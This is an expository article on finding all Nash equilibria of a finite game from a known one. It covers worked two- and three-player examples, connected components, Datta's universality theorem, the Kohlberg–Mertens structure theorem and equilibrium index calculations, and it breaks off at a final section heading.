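# How the Equilibria of a Finite Game Are Related, and Whether Knowing One Helps to Find the Rest

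## What McKelvey and McLennan asked, and two games for testing answers

In a finite game, a fixed number of players each pick one of finitely many options without seeing the others' choices. Every combination of picks gives each player a number, called the payoff. A Nash equilibrium (from here on, an equilibrium) is a way for everyone to play such that no player can gain by changing alone. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomize.

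Many games have more than one equilibrium. This makes play harder to predict, and it also causes a problem for computation, because most algorithms for finding equilibria stop at the first one they reach. Running the algorithm again may not help. In *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players*, Turocy (2016) ran a standard program from five random starting points on a game with nine equilibria, and the program returned the same equilibrium each time. Someone who has found one equilibrium would therefore like to know what they can infer from it about the rest.

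### The terms

A player's options are called *pure strategies*. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each of them, and its *support* is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. Players randomize independently, and each tries to maximize their expected payoff. A *best response* is a strategy that earns at least as much as any other against the opponents' strategies. An equilibrium consists of one mixed strategy per player, each a best response to the others. It is *totally mixed* if every player puts positive probability on all of their own pure strategies.

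Nash also supplied a test for whether a proposed set of strategies is an equilibrium. It takes a few lines of arithmetic, even when finding an equilibrium is hard. A mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy in its support is one. The test therefore computes the payoff each player would get from each of their pure strategies against the others' proposed play. For each player, the strategies in the support must all give the same payoff, and no strategy outside it may give a higher one.

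Under this test, a player who mixes must be indifferent among the strategies in the mix, and the *opponents'* probabilities create that indifference. With two players, the column player's probabilities therefore solve equations built from the row player's payoffs, and vice versa.

A two-player game is *nondegenerate* if no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than the number of pure strategies it plays with positive probability. Such a game has finitely many equilibria, and in each one both players use the same number of pure strategies. In *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, von Stengel (2002) explains that nondegeneracy is the normal case because a degenerate game needs some payoff to satisfy an exact equation, which has probability zero when payoffs are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. He also warns that games derived from a tree of successive moves are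 often degenerate, because the same outcome fills several cells of the payoff table.

In games with more than two players, the useful condition applies to each equilibrium instead of the whole game. An equilibrium is *regular* if it is isolated (no other equilibria lie arbitrarily close to it), no player has a best response outside the support, and the Jacobian of the indifference equations, the matrix of their partial derivatives, is nonsingular (has a nonzero determinant) at the equilibrium. A small change in the payoffs then moves the equilibrium slightly, without destroying or splitting it. John Harsanyi introduced the idea. According to *Regular Potential Games* (2017), the standard version today is a slight modification by Eric van Damme. Every equilibrium of a nondegenerate two-player game is regular.

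### The remark of 1996

*Computation of Equilibria in Finite Games*, a long survey by the economists Richard McKelvey and Andrew McLennan (1996), distinguishes finding a "sample" equilibrium, meaning any one, from finding all of them. Its sixth section covers algebraic methods for finding all of them. These methods treat the equilibria as the solutions of a system of polynomial equations and inequalities and try to find every solution. The computation they require grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

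Just before describing these methods, McKelvey and McLennan note that nobody had written about how to adapt the algebraic algorithms to the special form of the equations that games produce, or about how the algorithms might use knowledge of a sample equilibrium. They then say, in a sentence that later writers picked up, that an important idea when solving a game by hand is to "find one equilibrium, then ask how other equilibria might differ from this one". They add that neither theory nor computational experience yet supported this idea.

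The remark is only two or three sentences long, with no definition of the problem, no conjecture and no standard of success. It is also narrower than it sounds out of context, since it concerns the algebraic algorithms. For two-player games, the same survey had already described the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which can start from any known equilibrium and lead to another. The idea of using a known equilibrium to find others was therefore not new, although McKelvey and McLennan knew that this algorithm could miss some equilibria.

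If a known equilibrium is isolated, every other equilibrium differs from it in the strategies of at least two players. In a two-player game, both must change. Suppose instead that two equilibria differ only in player 1's strategy. Player 1 then has two best responses to the same opponents, so any mixture of the two is also a best response. With the other players' strategies fixed, each opponent's expected payoff is linear in player 1's probabilities, so a strategy that is a best response in both equilibria remains one when player 1 mixes. Every mixture therefore gives an equilibrium, and a line segment of equilibria joins the two, so neither is isolated. This is about the simplest deduction a known equilibrium allows about the others. It needs no further computation, but it leaves nearly all of the search still to do.

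### Three readings of the question

In *Some Algebraic Properties of a subclass of Finite Normal Form Games*, Gandhi and Chatterji (2010) turned the remark into a problem. They credit McKelvey and McLennan with asking whether some method can compute all the equilibria of a game from a single one, without repeating the procedure that found it. Using Galois theory, they answer yes for games with integer payoffs and only irrational equilibria, and they conclude that they have addressed the problem "partially". A few months later, in *An Algebraic Approach for Computing Equilibria*, Chatterji and Gandhi (2010) instead describe the problem as establishing relations among all the equilibria, and again give a partial answer.

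Neither wording defines success. "Without repeating the procedure" rules out one approach but doesn't limit how long another may take, so a method could meet this condition and still be slower than starting over. A relation among equilibria may also be true but useless for finding any of them, and the blending argument above is close to being an example. It is better to split the question into tasks that a procedure can pass or fail.

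The problem of **finding one more** is to take a game and one of its equilibria and produce a different equilibrium, if one exists. The weakest version requires doing this only once. A stronger version requires a procedure that can add the new equilibrium to the list and repeat.

**Deciding whether any equilibria are left** is a yes-or-no problem, given the game and the equilibria found so far. Von Stengel mentions wanting to know whether an equilibrium is unique as an example of why someone would want to find them all. McKelvey and McLennan's list of computational tasks, which comes almost immediately after the famous remark, begins with determining whether a game has an equilibrium with some additional property. Being different from the equilibria already found is such a property.

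**List all the rest faster than from scratch.** Knowing one equilibrium has to save work compared with a method that ignores it. This is the most natural reading of Gandhi and Chatterji, but the list itself can be enormous. Suppose two players each name one of *n* items, and both earn 1 if they name the same item and 0 otherwise. For any nonempty set of items, there is an equilibrium in which both players spread their probability evenly over that set. That makes 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, more than a million for twenty items. No method can write out a million equilibria quickly, even if it starts from a known one, so a fair comparison has to count the work per equilibrium or the work beyond writing the list.

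Listing all the remaining equilibria also settles the other two tasks. Given enough time, a procedure for finding one more equilibrium would settle all three, if it can exclude every equilibrium found so far and reliably reports when none remain. But a procedure that sometimes returns to an equilibrium already on the list does not establish whether any are left, and a proof that another equilibrium exists need not identify it. McKelvey and McLennan observe that knowing the number of equilibria makes it easier to compute them. The search can also stop once the list reaches that number.

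Two games serve as test cases. Both are small enough to solve completely by hand, so we can always see which equilibria a procedure has found and which it has missed.

### Example A: two players, three equilibria

Each player has three pure strategies. In each cell the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
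| **Row 3** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player's payoff rows are (0, 3, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and the column player's matrix is the transpose. The game is therefore symmetric, so any calculation for one player also applies to the other. Robert Wilson devised the game and Lloyd Shapley reported it in 1974. Theobald (2007), in *Enumerating the Nash equilibria of rank 1-games*, prints the matrices. McKelvey and McLennan cite Wilson's example because repeated runs of the Lemke–Howson algorithm, each starting from a solution already found, miss some of its equilibria. They add that small changes to the payoffs do not fix this.

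If the opponent plays strategies 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, a player's three pure strategies earn

- strategy 1: 3*y*₂
- strategy 2: 2*y*₁ + 2*y*₂
- strategy 3: 3*y*₁ + *y*₃

In each equilibrium both players use the same strategy.

*Both play strategy 3.* Against (0, 0, 1) the three strategies earn 0, 0 and 1. Strategy 3 is the only best response.

*Both play (1/3, 2/3, 0).* The strategies earn 2, 2 and 1. The first two tie, and the unused third earns less.

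*Both play (1/6, 1/3, 1/2).* All three earn 1. This equilibrium is totally mixed.

We can show that there are no other equilibria by checking the possible supports. The game is nondegenerate, so the two players' supports have equal size in any equilibrium. That leaves nineteen pairs to check: nine pairs of single strategies, nine pairs of two-strategy supports and one pair of full supports.

The best response to strategy 1 is 3, the best response to 2 is 1 and the best response to 3 is 3, so (3, 3) is the only equilibrium in single strategies. When both players use all three strategies, the three expressions must be equal. This requires *y*₂ = 2*y*₁ and *y*₃ = 3*y*₁, so the only solution is (1/6, 1/3, 1/2).

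If both players mix two strategies in equilibrium, the two strategies each player uses must tie for best against the other's mixture. An opponent who mixes 1 and 2 can make strategies 1 and 2 tie for best (by playing strategy 1 with probability 1/3) or strategies 2 and 3 (by playing it with probability 2/3). An opponent who mixes 2 and 3 can make only strategies 1 and 3 tie for best. Against an opponent who mixes 1 and 3, strategy 3 is always the only best reply. Only {1, 2} against {1, 2} meets the condition for both players.

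Three equilibria is few for a game of this size. The naming game with three items has seven, and *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026) proves that a nondegenerate game of this size has at most seven, even if one player has a fourth strategy.

Each player earns 1 when both play strategy 3, 1 in the totally mixed equilibrium, and 2 in the equilibrium where both play (1/3, 2/3, 0). An algorithm that stopped after finding strategy 3 would therefore miss an equilibrium that gives both players twice the payoff.

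### Example B: three players, nine equilibria

Three players each choose In or Out. A player who chooses Out gets a payoff of 0. A player who chooses In gets 1 if the other two make the same choice as each other and −3 if they don't.

Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities with which the other two players choose In. Their choices differ with probability *d* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). A player who chooses In gets 1 if the other two match and −3 if they differ, so the expected payoff from In is 1 − 4*d*. In is the better choice when *d* is below one quarter, Out is better when *d* is above one quarter, and the player is indifferent when *d* is exactly one quarter. The nine equilibria come in four kinds.

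| Kind | Number | Check |
|---|---|---|
| All three In | 1 | The other two never differ; In earns 1, more than 0 |
| Exactly one In | 3 | The player who is In faces two Outs and earns 1; either of the others would face one In and one Out and earn −3 by going In |
| One Out, the others In with probability 1/4 | 3 | Each mixing player faces a certain Out and a 1/4 chance of In, so the chance of a difference is 1/4 and In earns 0; for the player who is Out the chance is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, and In would earn −1/2 |
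| All three In with the same probability *p* = 1/2 ± √2/4 | 2 | The chance of a difference is 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2 × (1/4 − 1/8) = 1/4, so In earns 0 |

In decimals, the probabilities in the last row are about 0.854 and 0.146.

A change of variable shows that the list is complete. Each player's strategy can be described by the number 1 − 2 × (probability of In), which is 1 if the player always chooses Out, −1 if the player always chooses In, and strictly between the two for a mix. If the other two players' numbers are *a* and *b*, the payoff from In simplifies to 2*ab* − 1. A player therefore chooses In when *ab* is greater than 1/2, chooses Out when it is less than 1/2, and can mix only when it equals 1/2.

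If all three players mix, all three pairwise products equal 1/2, so the numbers are all 1/√2 or all −1/√2, which gives the two totally mixed equilibria. If exactly two players mix, the third has the number 1 or −1, and the mixing players must both have 1/2 or both have −1/2. Either way the product of their numbers is 1/4, so the third player prefers Out and the other two each choose In with probability 1/4. This gives three equilibria, one for each player who could stay out. One player cannot mix alone, since the product of the other two numbers would be 1 or −1. If no one mixes, a player wants In exactly when the other two choose alike, so there is an equilibrium when all are In or exactly one is, but not when two are In or none is.

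All nine equilibria are regular. In the seven outside the last row of the table, no player has an unused best response, and where two players mix, each one's indifference equation determines the other's probability. For the totally mixed pair, the Jacobian of the three equations in the players' numbers *a*, *b* and *c* has determinant 16*abc*, which is nonzero at both equilibria.

Nine is also the maximum number of isolated equilibria when three players have two strategies each, according to Turocy. The five random starts all ended in the same place on McKelvey and McLennan's own example, which has nine equilibria, two of them totally mixed, as in Example B.

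Example B also shows that the blending argument cannot be strengthened. Player 3 is Out both in the equilibrium where only player 1 is In and in the one where only player 2 is In. These two equilibria therefore differ in the strategies of exactly two players, the minimum for isolated equilibria.

The √2 reflects a more basic difference from Example A. McKelvey and McLennan point out that the polynomials defining an equilibrium of an *n*-player game have degree *n* − 1. With two players they are linear, so once the support is known, whole-number payoffs lead to probabilities that are fractions, as in Example A. With three players they are quadratic, and the probabilities may be irrational. *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities* (2025) gives a three-player game, again with two strategies each and with payoffs of only 0, 1 and 2, whose single equilibrium has irrational probabilities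 involving √13. A support can also have several separate equilibria. In Example B, two totally mixed equilibria share the full support, so knowing one does not complete the search of that support.

A 2 × 2 × 2 game has only 27 combinations of supports to examine, because each of the three players has three possible supports. Even so, there was no complete treatment of the general case for a long time. In *Automated equilibrium analysis of 2 × 2 × 2 games*, Jahani and von Stengel (2022) presented what they describe as the first algorithm to compute the whole set of equilibria for arbitrary payoffs, including the degenerate cases that Example B avoids.

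## Whether the known equilibrium is isolated or part of a connected set

Someone who knows one equilibrium should first check whether the players can shift their probabilities slightly and still be in equilibrium. At a regular equilibrium they cannot, but an equilibrium that is not regular may lie on a segment, a curve or a larger set of equilibria. A *component* is a maximal connected set of equilibria of a game, so an isolated equilibrium is a component with a single point. If the component is larger, finding another equilibrium is trivial, because moving along the component gives infinitely many. Finding the other components is harder.

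### Two players

By Nash's test, in an equilibrium every pure strategy either has probability zero or is a best response. Suppose we choose, for each pure strategy of both players, which of the two must hold. The conditions on the row player's mixed strategy *x* are all linear, since they require certain rows to have probability zero and certain columns to be best responses to *x*. The conditions on the column player's mixed strategy *y* are of the same kind, and no condition involves both *x* and *y*. The solutions therefore form a product *S* × *T* of two convex polytopes (bounded shapes with flat sides, such as points, segments and polygons). With *m* rows and *n* columns there are 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ ways to make these choices, so the set of all equilibria is a finite union of such products.

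A *Nash subset* is a nonempty product set *S* × *T* in which every pair (*x*, *y*) is an equilibrium, so either player can switch to another strategy in their set and the result is still an equilibrium. It is *maximal* if no larger Nash subset contains it. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) traces the idea to Nash, who called these sets "sub-solutions". Maximal Nash subsets can overlap, and those linked by a chain of overlaps together form a connected component of the set of equilibria.

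A 2 × 2 game from the 2002 survey by von Stengel has two that overlap:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

Row 1 is always a best response, and Row 2 ties with it only when the column player is certain to play Column 2. Likewise, Column 2 is always a best response, and Column 1 ties with it only when the row player is certain to play Row 1. The equilibria are therefore Row 1 against any mixture of columns, and any mixture of rows against Column 2. These two segments meet at (Row 1, Column 2), where both players earn 1, so they form a single component. Moving along the first segment to (Row 1, Column 1) raises the row player's payoff to 2, and moving along the second to (Row 2, Column 2) raises the column player's payoff to 2. These two endpoints are not interchangeable, because combining Row 2 from one with Column 1 from the other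 gives a cell where the row player would rather switch to Row 1.

Another of his examples has a segment and an isolated equilibrium:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Row 3** | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

Suppose the known equilibrium is (Row 3, Column 1). Against Row 3 the column player earns 4 from either column, so they could play Column 2 with some probability *q*. Row 3 would still earn 3, while Row 1 would earn 6*q* and Row 2 would earn 2 + 3*q*. Row 3 is therefore a best response for every *q* from 0 to 1/3, and these values give a segment of equilibria. The game has one more equilibrium, in which the row player mixes Rows 1 and 2 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and the column player plays Column 2 with probability 2/3. It can't be reached from the segment by moving continuously through equilibria of this game.

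The calculation with *q* is half of a complete test for two-player games. The full test first fixes *x* and searches for another *y* that uses only best responses to *x* and keeps every row in the support of *x* a best response. It then fixes *y* and searches for another *x* in the same way. The conditions are linear, so linear programming can settle both searches quickly. The known equilibrium lies on a segment of equilibria if either search succeeds, and is isolated if both fail. This is because any polytope product containing (*x*, *y*) and some other point would let at least one player move alone, so one of the searches would succeed. The products that do not contain (*x*, *y*) are closed and finite in number, so they stay some distance away from it.

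An unused best response is a reason to run this test, but the equilibrium may still be isolated. Suppose two players each have two options, and both earn 1 if both choose the second option and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the first option is an equilibrium, and the second option is an unused best response for each player. This equilibrium is isolated because if either player puts any positive probability on the second option, the other strictly prefers the second option too.

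A small change in payoffs can also destroy a segment. In the 3 × 2 game, if the column player's payoff from Column 2 rises slightly in every row, the column player is no longer indifferent against Row 3, and the segment disappears. If the payoff from Column 1 rises slightly instead, two equilibria remain, one near each end of the segment. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, therefore studied the stability of sets of equilibria. They proved that every game has a stable component, meaning one that has an equilibrium of every slightly changed game near it. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) calls the components with a nonzero index essential. The index is an integer, which the next section computes.

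### Three or more players

With more than two players, once we fix which condition each pure strategy must meet, the resulting equations and inequalities are polynomial instead of linear. A set defined this way is called *semi-algebraic*. Every semi-algebraic set has finitely many connected pieces, and a continuous path joins any two points in the same piece. The equilibria of a game with any number of players therefore form finitely many components, but with more than two players these need not consist of polytopes.

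Equilibria with the same support can be disconnected from each other, like the two totally mixed equilibria of Example B. *Finding All Nash Equilibria of a Finite Game Using Polynomial Algebra* reduces the indifference equations of a general 2 × 2 × 2 game to a single quadratic equation. The discriminant determines whether there are two real solutions or none, and a real solution is an equilibrium only if its probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

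Example B shows what happens between the two cases. Suppose a player who chooses In loses *k* when the other two players' choices differ from each other. The original game has *k* = 3. Let each player's number be 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is that player's probability of choosing In. A player is indifferent when the product of the other two players' numbers is (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1).

- If *k* is above 1, this value is positive and there are two totally mixed equilibria, as before.
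- If *k* is below 1, there are none. All three pairwise products would have to be negative, but multiplying the three together gives a square.
- If *k* is exactly 1, all three products must be zero. Two players must then choose In with probability 1/2, and the third may do anything.

At *k* = 1 the equilibria with full support thus form three segments, which cross at the point where everyone tosses a fair coin.

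The set can also bend. In *A vector bundle approach to Nash equilibria*, Abo, Portakal and Sodomaco (2025) give indifference equations for three players with two strategies each. If *p*, *q* and *r* are the probabilities with which players 1, 2 and 3 choose their first strategies, the equations are

- (1 − *q*)*r* = 2*qr* + 2(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) for player 1
- *p* = 2(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) for player 2
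- 3*p*(1 − *q*) + 4(1 − *p*)*q* = 2*pq* + 2(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) for player 3

Three equations in three unknowns normally have isolated solutions. These have a whole curve of them:

*p* = *s*/(1 + *s*), *q* = (2 − 3*s*)/(6 − 5*s*), *r* = 1 − *s*/2, for any *s* between 0 and 2/3.

Taking *s* = 2/5 gives the equilibrium (2/7, 1/5, 4/5), and *s* = 1/2 gives (1/3, 1/7, 3/4). The point halfway between them does not satisfy player 2's equation, so averaging these two equilibria does not produce a third.

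The two-player test would miss this curve because any two of the probabilities on it determine the third, so no player can move alone and all three have to change together. With three or more players, a singular Jacobian does not settle whether an equilibrium is isolated. The equilibrium may lie on a curve, or it may be an isolated point where two solutions have merged. Abo and colleagues mention 2 × 2 × 2 games where such merging occurs.

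Mergers and curves of solutions are both exceptional. Abo and colleagues show that a 2 × 2 × 2 game has two separate solutions, real or complex, unless its payoffs satisfy a particular polynomial equation of degree six. Curves of solutions occur only at singular points of the surface that this equation defines, so they are rarer than mergers.

### Datta's universality theorem

No general rule about the shapes that sets of equilibria can take tells someone who knows one equilibrium what to expect nearby. A *real algebraic variety* is the set of real solutions to finitely many polynomial equations. Datta proved in *Universality of Nash Equilibria* (2003) that every real algebraic variety is isomorphic to the set of totally mixed equilibria of some three-player game. Every such variety is also isomorphic to the set of totally mixed equilibria of some game, usually with more players, in which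 each player has two pure strategies.

"Isomorphic" here means stably isomorphic. Two sets are isomorphic in the stricter sense if there is a one-to-one correspondence between their points that is continuous in both directions and has a semi-algebraic graph. Stable isomorphism also allows a set to be thickened by adding free coordinates, which turns a circle into a cylinder, for example. If the variety can be defined by no more equations than unknowns, Datta's construction does not require thickening.

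The construction starts from what payoffs can and cannot do. In an indifference equation, no term can contain a square or a product of two probabilities of the same opponent, but within that limit suitable payoffs can produce any coefficients. Datta gets around the limit with Horner's rule, which evaluates a polynomial by repeated multiplication and addition. For example, the equation α*x*³ + β*x*² + γ*x* + δ = 0 becomes

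*u* = α*x* + β, *v* = *xu* + γ, 0 = *xv* + δ.

Player 1's probabilities represent unknowns such as *x*. Player 2's probabilities represent intermediate results such as *u* and *v*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Player 3's payoffs are chosen to enforce the equations, which involve only the other two players' probabilities. The indifference conditions of players 1 and 2 can still be used to determine player 3's probabilities.

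For a variety given by *m* equations in *n* unknowns, with no unknown raised above the power *d*, the three players need *n* + 1, *D* − *m* + 1 and *D* + 1 pure strategies, where *D* = *m*((1 + *d*)ⁿ − 1). This assumes that the unknowns are positive and sum to less than 1, which a change of variables can arrange. For a circle, the formula gives 3, 8 and 9 strategies. The version in which each player has two strategies needs *nd* + *m* players, or five for a circle.

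The set of totally mixed equilibria of a three-player game can therefore be disconnected or have holes, and no fixed limit on its dimension holds for all such games. *Nashtopes and their A-discriminants* (2026) still describes the theorem as a fundamental obstruction to classifying the solution sets of the indifference equations.

Datta also shows that for any polynomial of degree *d* in one unknown, there is a three-player game with one isolated, totally mixed equilibrium for each root between 0 and 1. Player 1 has two strategies and, at each equilibrium, plays the first with probability equal to the corresponding root. The other two players have ⌈*d*/2⌉ + 1 strategies each. So for any ten different numbers between 0 and 1, some game with 2, 6 and 6 strategies has exactly ten totally mixed equilibria, with those numbers as player 1's probabilities. Nine of the numbers don't constrain the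 tenth, so any relation among the equilibria must come from the particular game's payoffs.

Datta's theorem concerns specially chosen payoffs and leaves out equilibria with unused strategies. Datta also points out that a complicated set of equilibria may still be computable. *Universality of Nash Components* (Balkenborg and Vermeulen, 2012) shows that a single component can take the shape of any connected polyhedral set, even when all players always receive the same payoff as one another. *On the topology of the set of Nash equilibria* (Balkenborg and Vermeulen, 2019) shows that for every nonempty compact semi-algebraic set, some game has a complete set of equilibria homeomorphic to it, meaning that the two sets can be matched one-to-one in a way that is continuous in both directions.

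### The structure theorem

The equilibria of one game may thus form separate pieces of almost any shape. The structure is much simpler if the payoffs may vary too. For a fixed number of players and strategies, Kohlberg and Mertens considered all pairs of a game and one of its equilibria. They proved that the set of these pairs is homeomorphic to the space of payoffs, which consists of all lists of numbers that could fill the payoff table. That space has no gaps or holes, so the pairs form one connected surface, generally of many dimensions.

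*Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (2018) gives the matching explicitly for two players. Every game splits into a base game, in which each pure strategy's payoffs average zero over the opponent's strategies, and a list of bonuses, one for each pure strategy. A *bonus* is a fixed amount added to a strategy's payoff whatever the opponent does. The matching keeps the base game and replaces each bonus with the strategy's expected payoff in the equilibrium plus the probability that it is played there.

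These new numbers are enough to recover the equilibrium. For each player, there is a level for which the amounts by which the player's numbers exceed it add up to 1. A strategy's probability is the amount by which its number exceeds that level, or zero if it doesn't, and the rest of the number is the strategy's expected payoff. The original bonuses then follow by subtraction. Any choice of numbers gives an equilibrium of some game made by adding bonuses to the same base game.

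Two equilibria of one game share a base game and differ only in their heights. If we move in a straight line from one set of heights to the other, every point gives a game that differs from the original only in its bonuses, and an equilibrium of that game. In Example A, where both players always have the same heights, the equilibrium in which both play strategy 3 has heights (0, 0, 2), and the one at (1/3, 2/3, 0) has heights (7/3, 8/3, 1). The bonuses, relative to the original game, change along the line between them as follows.

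| Fraction of the way | Both players' strategy | Bonuses for strategies 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3/11 | (0, 0, 1) | 7/11, 8/11, −3/11 |
| 1/2 | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | 0, 0, 0 |
| 5/7 | (8/21, 13/21, 0) | −4/7, −5/7, 1/7 |
| 1 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

At first both players keep playing strategy 3 while the bonuses make it less attractive. At 3/11 of the way, strategy 2 ties with it and enters the mix. Halfway along, the bonuses are back to zero and the players are in the totally mixed equilibrium of the original game. In general, a line between two equilibria need not pass through a third. It does here because the totally mixed equilibrium of Example A happens to be the average of the other two.

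More importantly, drawing the line required knowing both endpoints. Someone who knows only one equilibrium can change the bonuses in some direction and follow the equilibrium, as path-following algorithms do, but the theorem does not show which directions lead back to the original game at a new equilibrium. Nor does it show whether a new equilibrium exists, since it also holds for games with only one.

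Changing the payoffs steadily, instead of the heights, brings a further difficulty, because the equilibrium being followed can disappear where the surface folds over the space of payoffs. In the modified Example B, the two totally mixed equilibria approach each other as *k* falls towards 1, and below 1 neither continues as a totally mixed equilibrium. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (Harré, Harris and McCallum, 2019) describes the same geometry in Gérard Debreu's work on market equilibria, where a small change to an economy at a critical point can suddenly change its set of equilibria.

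The theorem also depends on which payoffs may vary. For two players, *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* proves a version in which the sum of the two players' payoffs in every cell stays fixed, so a path between two equilibria need not change those sums. For games played as a tree of successive moves, according to *Structure theorems for game trees*, the corresponding statement about equilibrium outcomes is false if only the payoffs at the ends of the tree may vary. A version holds if the players must make every path through the tree possible.

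## Computing the index of the known equilibrium, and what it implies about the others

The structure theorem gives rise to a number, the *index*, that can be calculated for a known equilibrium. At a regular equilibrium, the index is +1 or −1, and calculating it takes one or two determinants. The indices of all the equilibria of a game add up to +1, so the index of one equilibrium limits what the rest can be and sometimes proves that others exist.

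### The formulas

Lloyd Shapley introduced the index for two-player games in 1974. Let *k* be the number of pure strategies that each player uses in an equilibrium of a nondegenerate game. Keep only the *k* rows and *k* columns in use, and call what remains of the two payoff tables *A* and *B*. If all payoffs are positive, the determinant definition that von Stengel gives reduces to

index = (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ × the sign of (det *A* × det *B*).

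Adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs doesn't change the equilibria, so we can always make the payoffs positive first. It is enough for both players' equilibrium payoffs to be positive, as they are throughout Example A.

In Example A, the column player's block is always the transpose of the row player's, so the two determinants are equal and their product is positive. The index therefore depends only on *k*.

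| Equilibrium of Example A | *k* | det *A* = det *B* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play strategy 3 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Both play (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2 | −6 | −1 |
| Both play (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | 3 | −6 | +1 |

With more than two players, the sign of a Jacobian determinant replaces Shapley's formula. We first drop every strategy that the equilibrium leaves unused, which does not affect the index of a regular equilibrium. For each player, we then choose one of the remaining strategies as a base. Each of the player's other remaining strategies gives one variable, its probability, and one equation, which sets the base's payoff minus that strategy's payoff to zero. The index is the sign of the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives of these payoff differences, with the differences and variables in the same order. Pahl (2026), in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*, proves that these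 payoff differences give the index of any isolated totally mixed equilibrium.

For Example B, let Out be the base and let *a*, *b* and *c* be the players' numbers, each 1 − 2 × (probability of In). Player 1's equation has the left-hand side 1 − 2*bc*. Raising player 2's probability of In lowers *b* at twice the rate, so the derivative is 4*c*, and for player 3's probability it is 4*b*. The full matrix is

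| | Player 1's probability | Player 2's probability | Player 3's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's equation** | 0 | 4*c* | 4*b* |
| **Player 2's equation** | 4*c* | 0 | 4*a* |
| **Player 3's equation** | 4*b* | 4*a* | 0 |

and its determinant is 128*abc*. At the totally mixed equilibrium where everyone chooses In with probability 1/2 − √2/4, the three numbers are positive and the index is +1. At the one with probability 1/2 + √2/4 they are negative and the index is −1.

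If player 3 is Out and the other two mix, *c* is 1 and only the top left two-by-two block remains. Its determinant is −16, so the index is −1. If no player mixes, there is nothing to differentiate, and the index is +1 by convention.

| Equilibria of Example B | Number | Index of each |
|---|---|---|
| All three In | 1 | +1 |
| Exactly one In | 3 | +1 |
| One Out, the others In with probability 1/4 | 3 | −1 |
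| All In with probability 1/2 − √2/4 | 1 | +1 |
| All In with probability 1/2 + √2/4 | 1 | −1 |

That makes five of +1 and four of −1.

### Why the indices add up to +1

Nash's existence proof uses a map from the set of mixed-strategy combinations to itself. The map shifts probability towards pure strategies that do better than the player's current mixture, and its fixed points are exactly the equilibria. In *On Sustainable Equilibria*, Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2020) compute this map for the naming game with two items when both players name the first item with the same probability *x*. The map sends 0.25 to about 0.22 and 0.75 to about 0.78, and leaves 0, 1/2 and 1 unchanged.

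The graph of any smooth map from the interval [0, 1] to itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. McLennan (2016), in *The Index +1 Principle*, gives index +1 to a point where the graph crosses the diagonal downwards and −1 to a point where it crosses upwards. The crossings alternate, with one more downwards than upwards, so the indices add up to +1. In the naming game the upward crossing is at 1/2.

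In higher dimensions the crossings have no left-to-right order, so the proof needs topology. Govindan and colleagues derive the sum of the indices from the structure theorem. Roughly, one can gradually change the payoffs of any game until each player has one strategy that is best whatever the others do. The resulting game has a single equilibrium, with index +1. Equilibria may appear or vanish along the way, but only in groups whose indices cancel. For example, a small payoff change in the 3 × 2 game can replace the segment with two equilibria whose indices have opposite signs and cancel.

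### What follows for the other equilibria

If every equilibrium is regular, each has index +1 or −1 and the indices add up to +1, so there is one more +1 than −1 and the number of equilibria is odd. A list with an even number of equilibria is therefore incomplete, and so is any list whose indices do not add up to +1. In Example A, the two equilibria of index +1 give a total of +2, so someone who knows only those two can be sure that an equilibrium of index −1 is missing.

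If the known equilibrium has index −1, there must be others. Their indices sum to +2, so at least two of them have index +1. In Example A, computing one or two determinants shows that (1/3, 2/3, 0) has index −1, so the game has at least two other equilibria. It has exactly two, but the calculation does not locate them.

A known +1 proves nothing. The others then add up to zero, which is also the total when there are none.

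Counting the pure equilibria gives a stronger bound. An equilibrium is *strict* if each player's strategy is their only best response, and every strict equilibrium is pure and has index +1. When all equilibria are regular, every pure one is strict, so a game with *p* pure equilibria has at least *p* − 1 equilibria of index −1, all of them mixed. Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti published a bound of this kind in 1993. It is easy to compute, because checking every cell of the payoff table finds all the pure equilibria. Example B has four pure equilibria, so it must have at least three mixed ones. It actually has five, which is more than the bound because the bound doesn't count mixed equilibria with index +1 or the equilibria with index −1 that offset them.

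The sum rule can also prove that an equilibrium is unique. If we can show that every equilibrium of a regular game must have index +1, there can be only one, because the indices sum to +1. This is the case in two-player zero-sum games, where the column player's payoffs are a constant minus the row player's. If the constant is large enough to keep all payoffs positive, the two determinants in Shapley's formula have the same sign when *k* is odd and opposite signs when *k* is even. The factor (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ cancels this difference, so every equilibrium has index +1. A nondegenerate zero-sum game therefore has exactly one equilibrium.

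### Which sign a known equilibrium is likely to have

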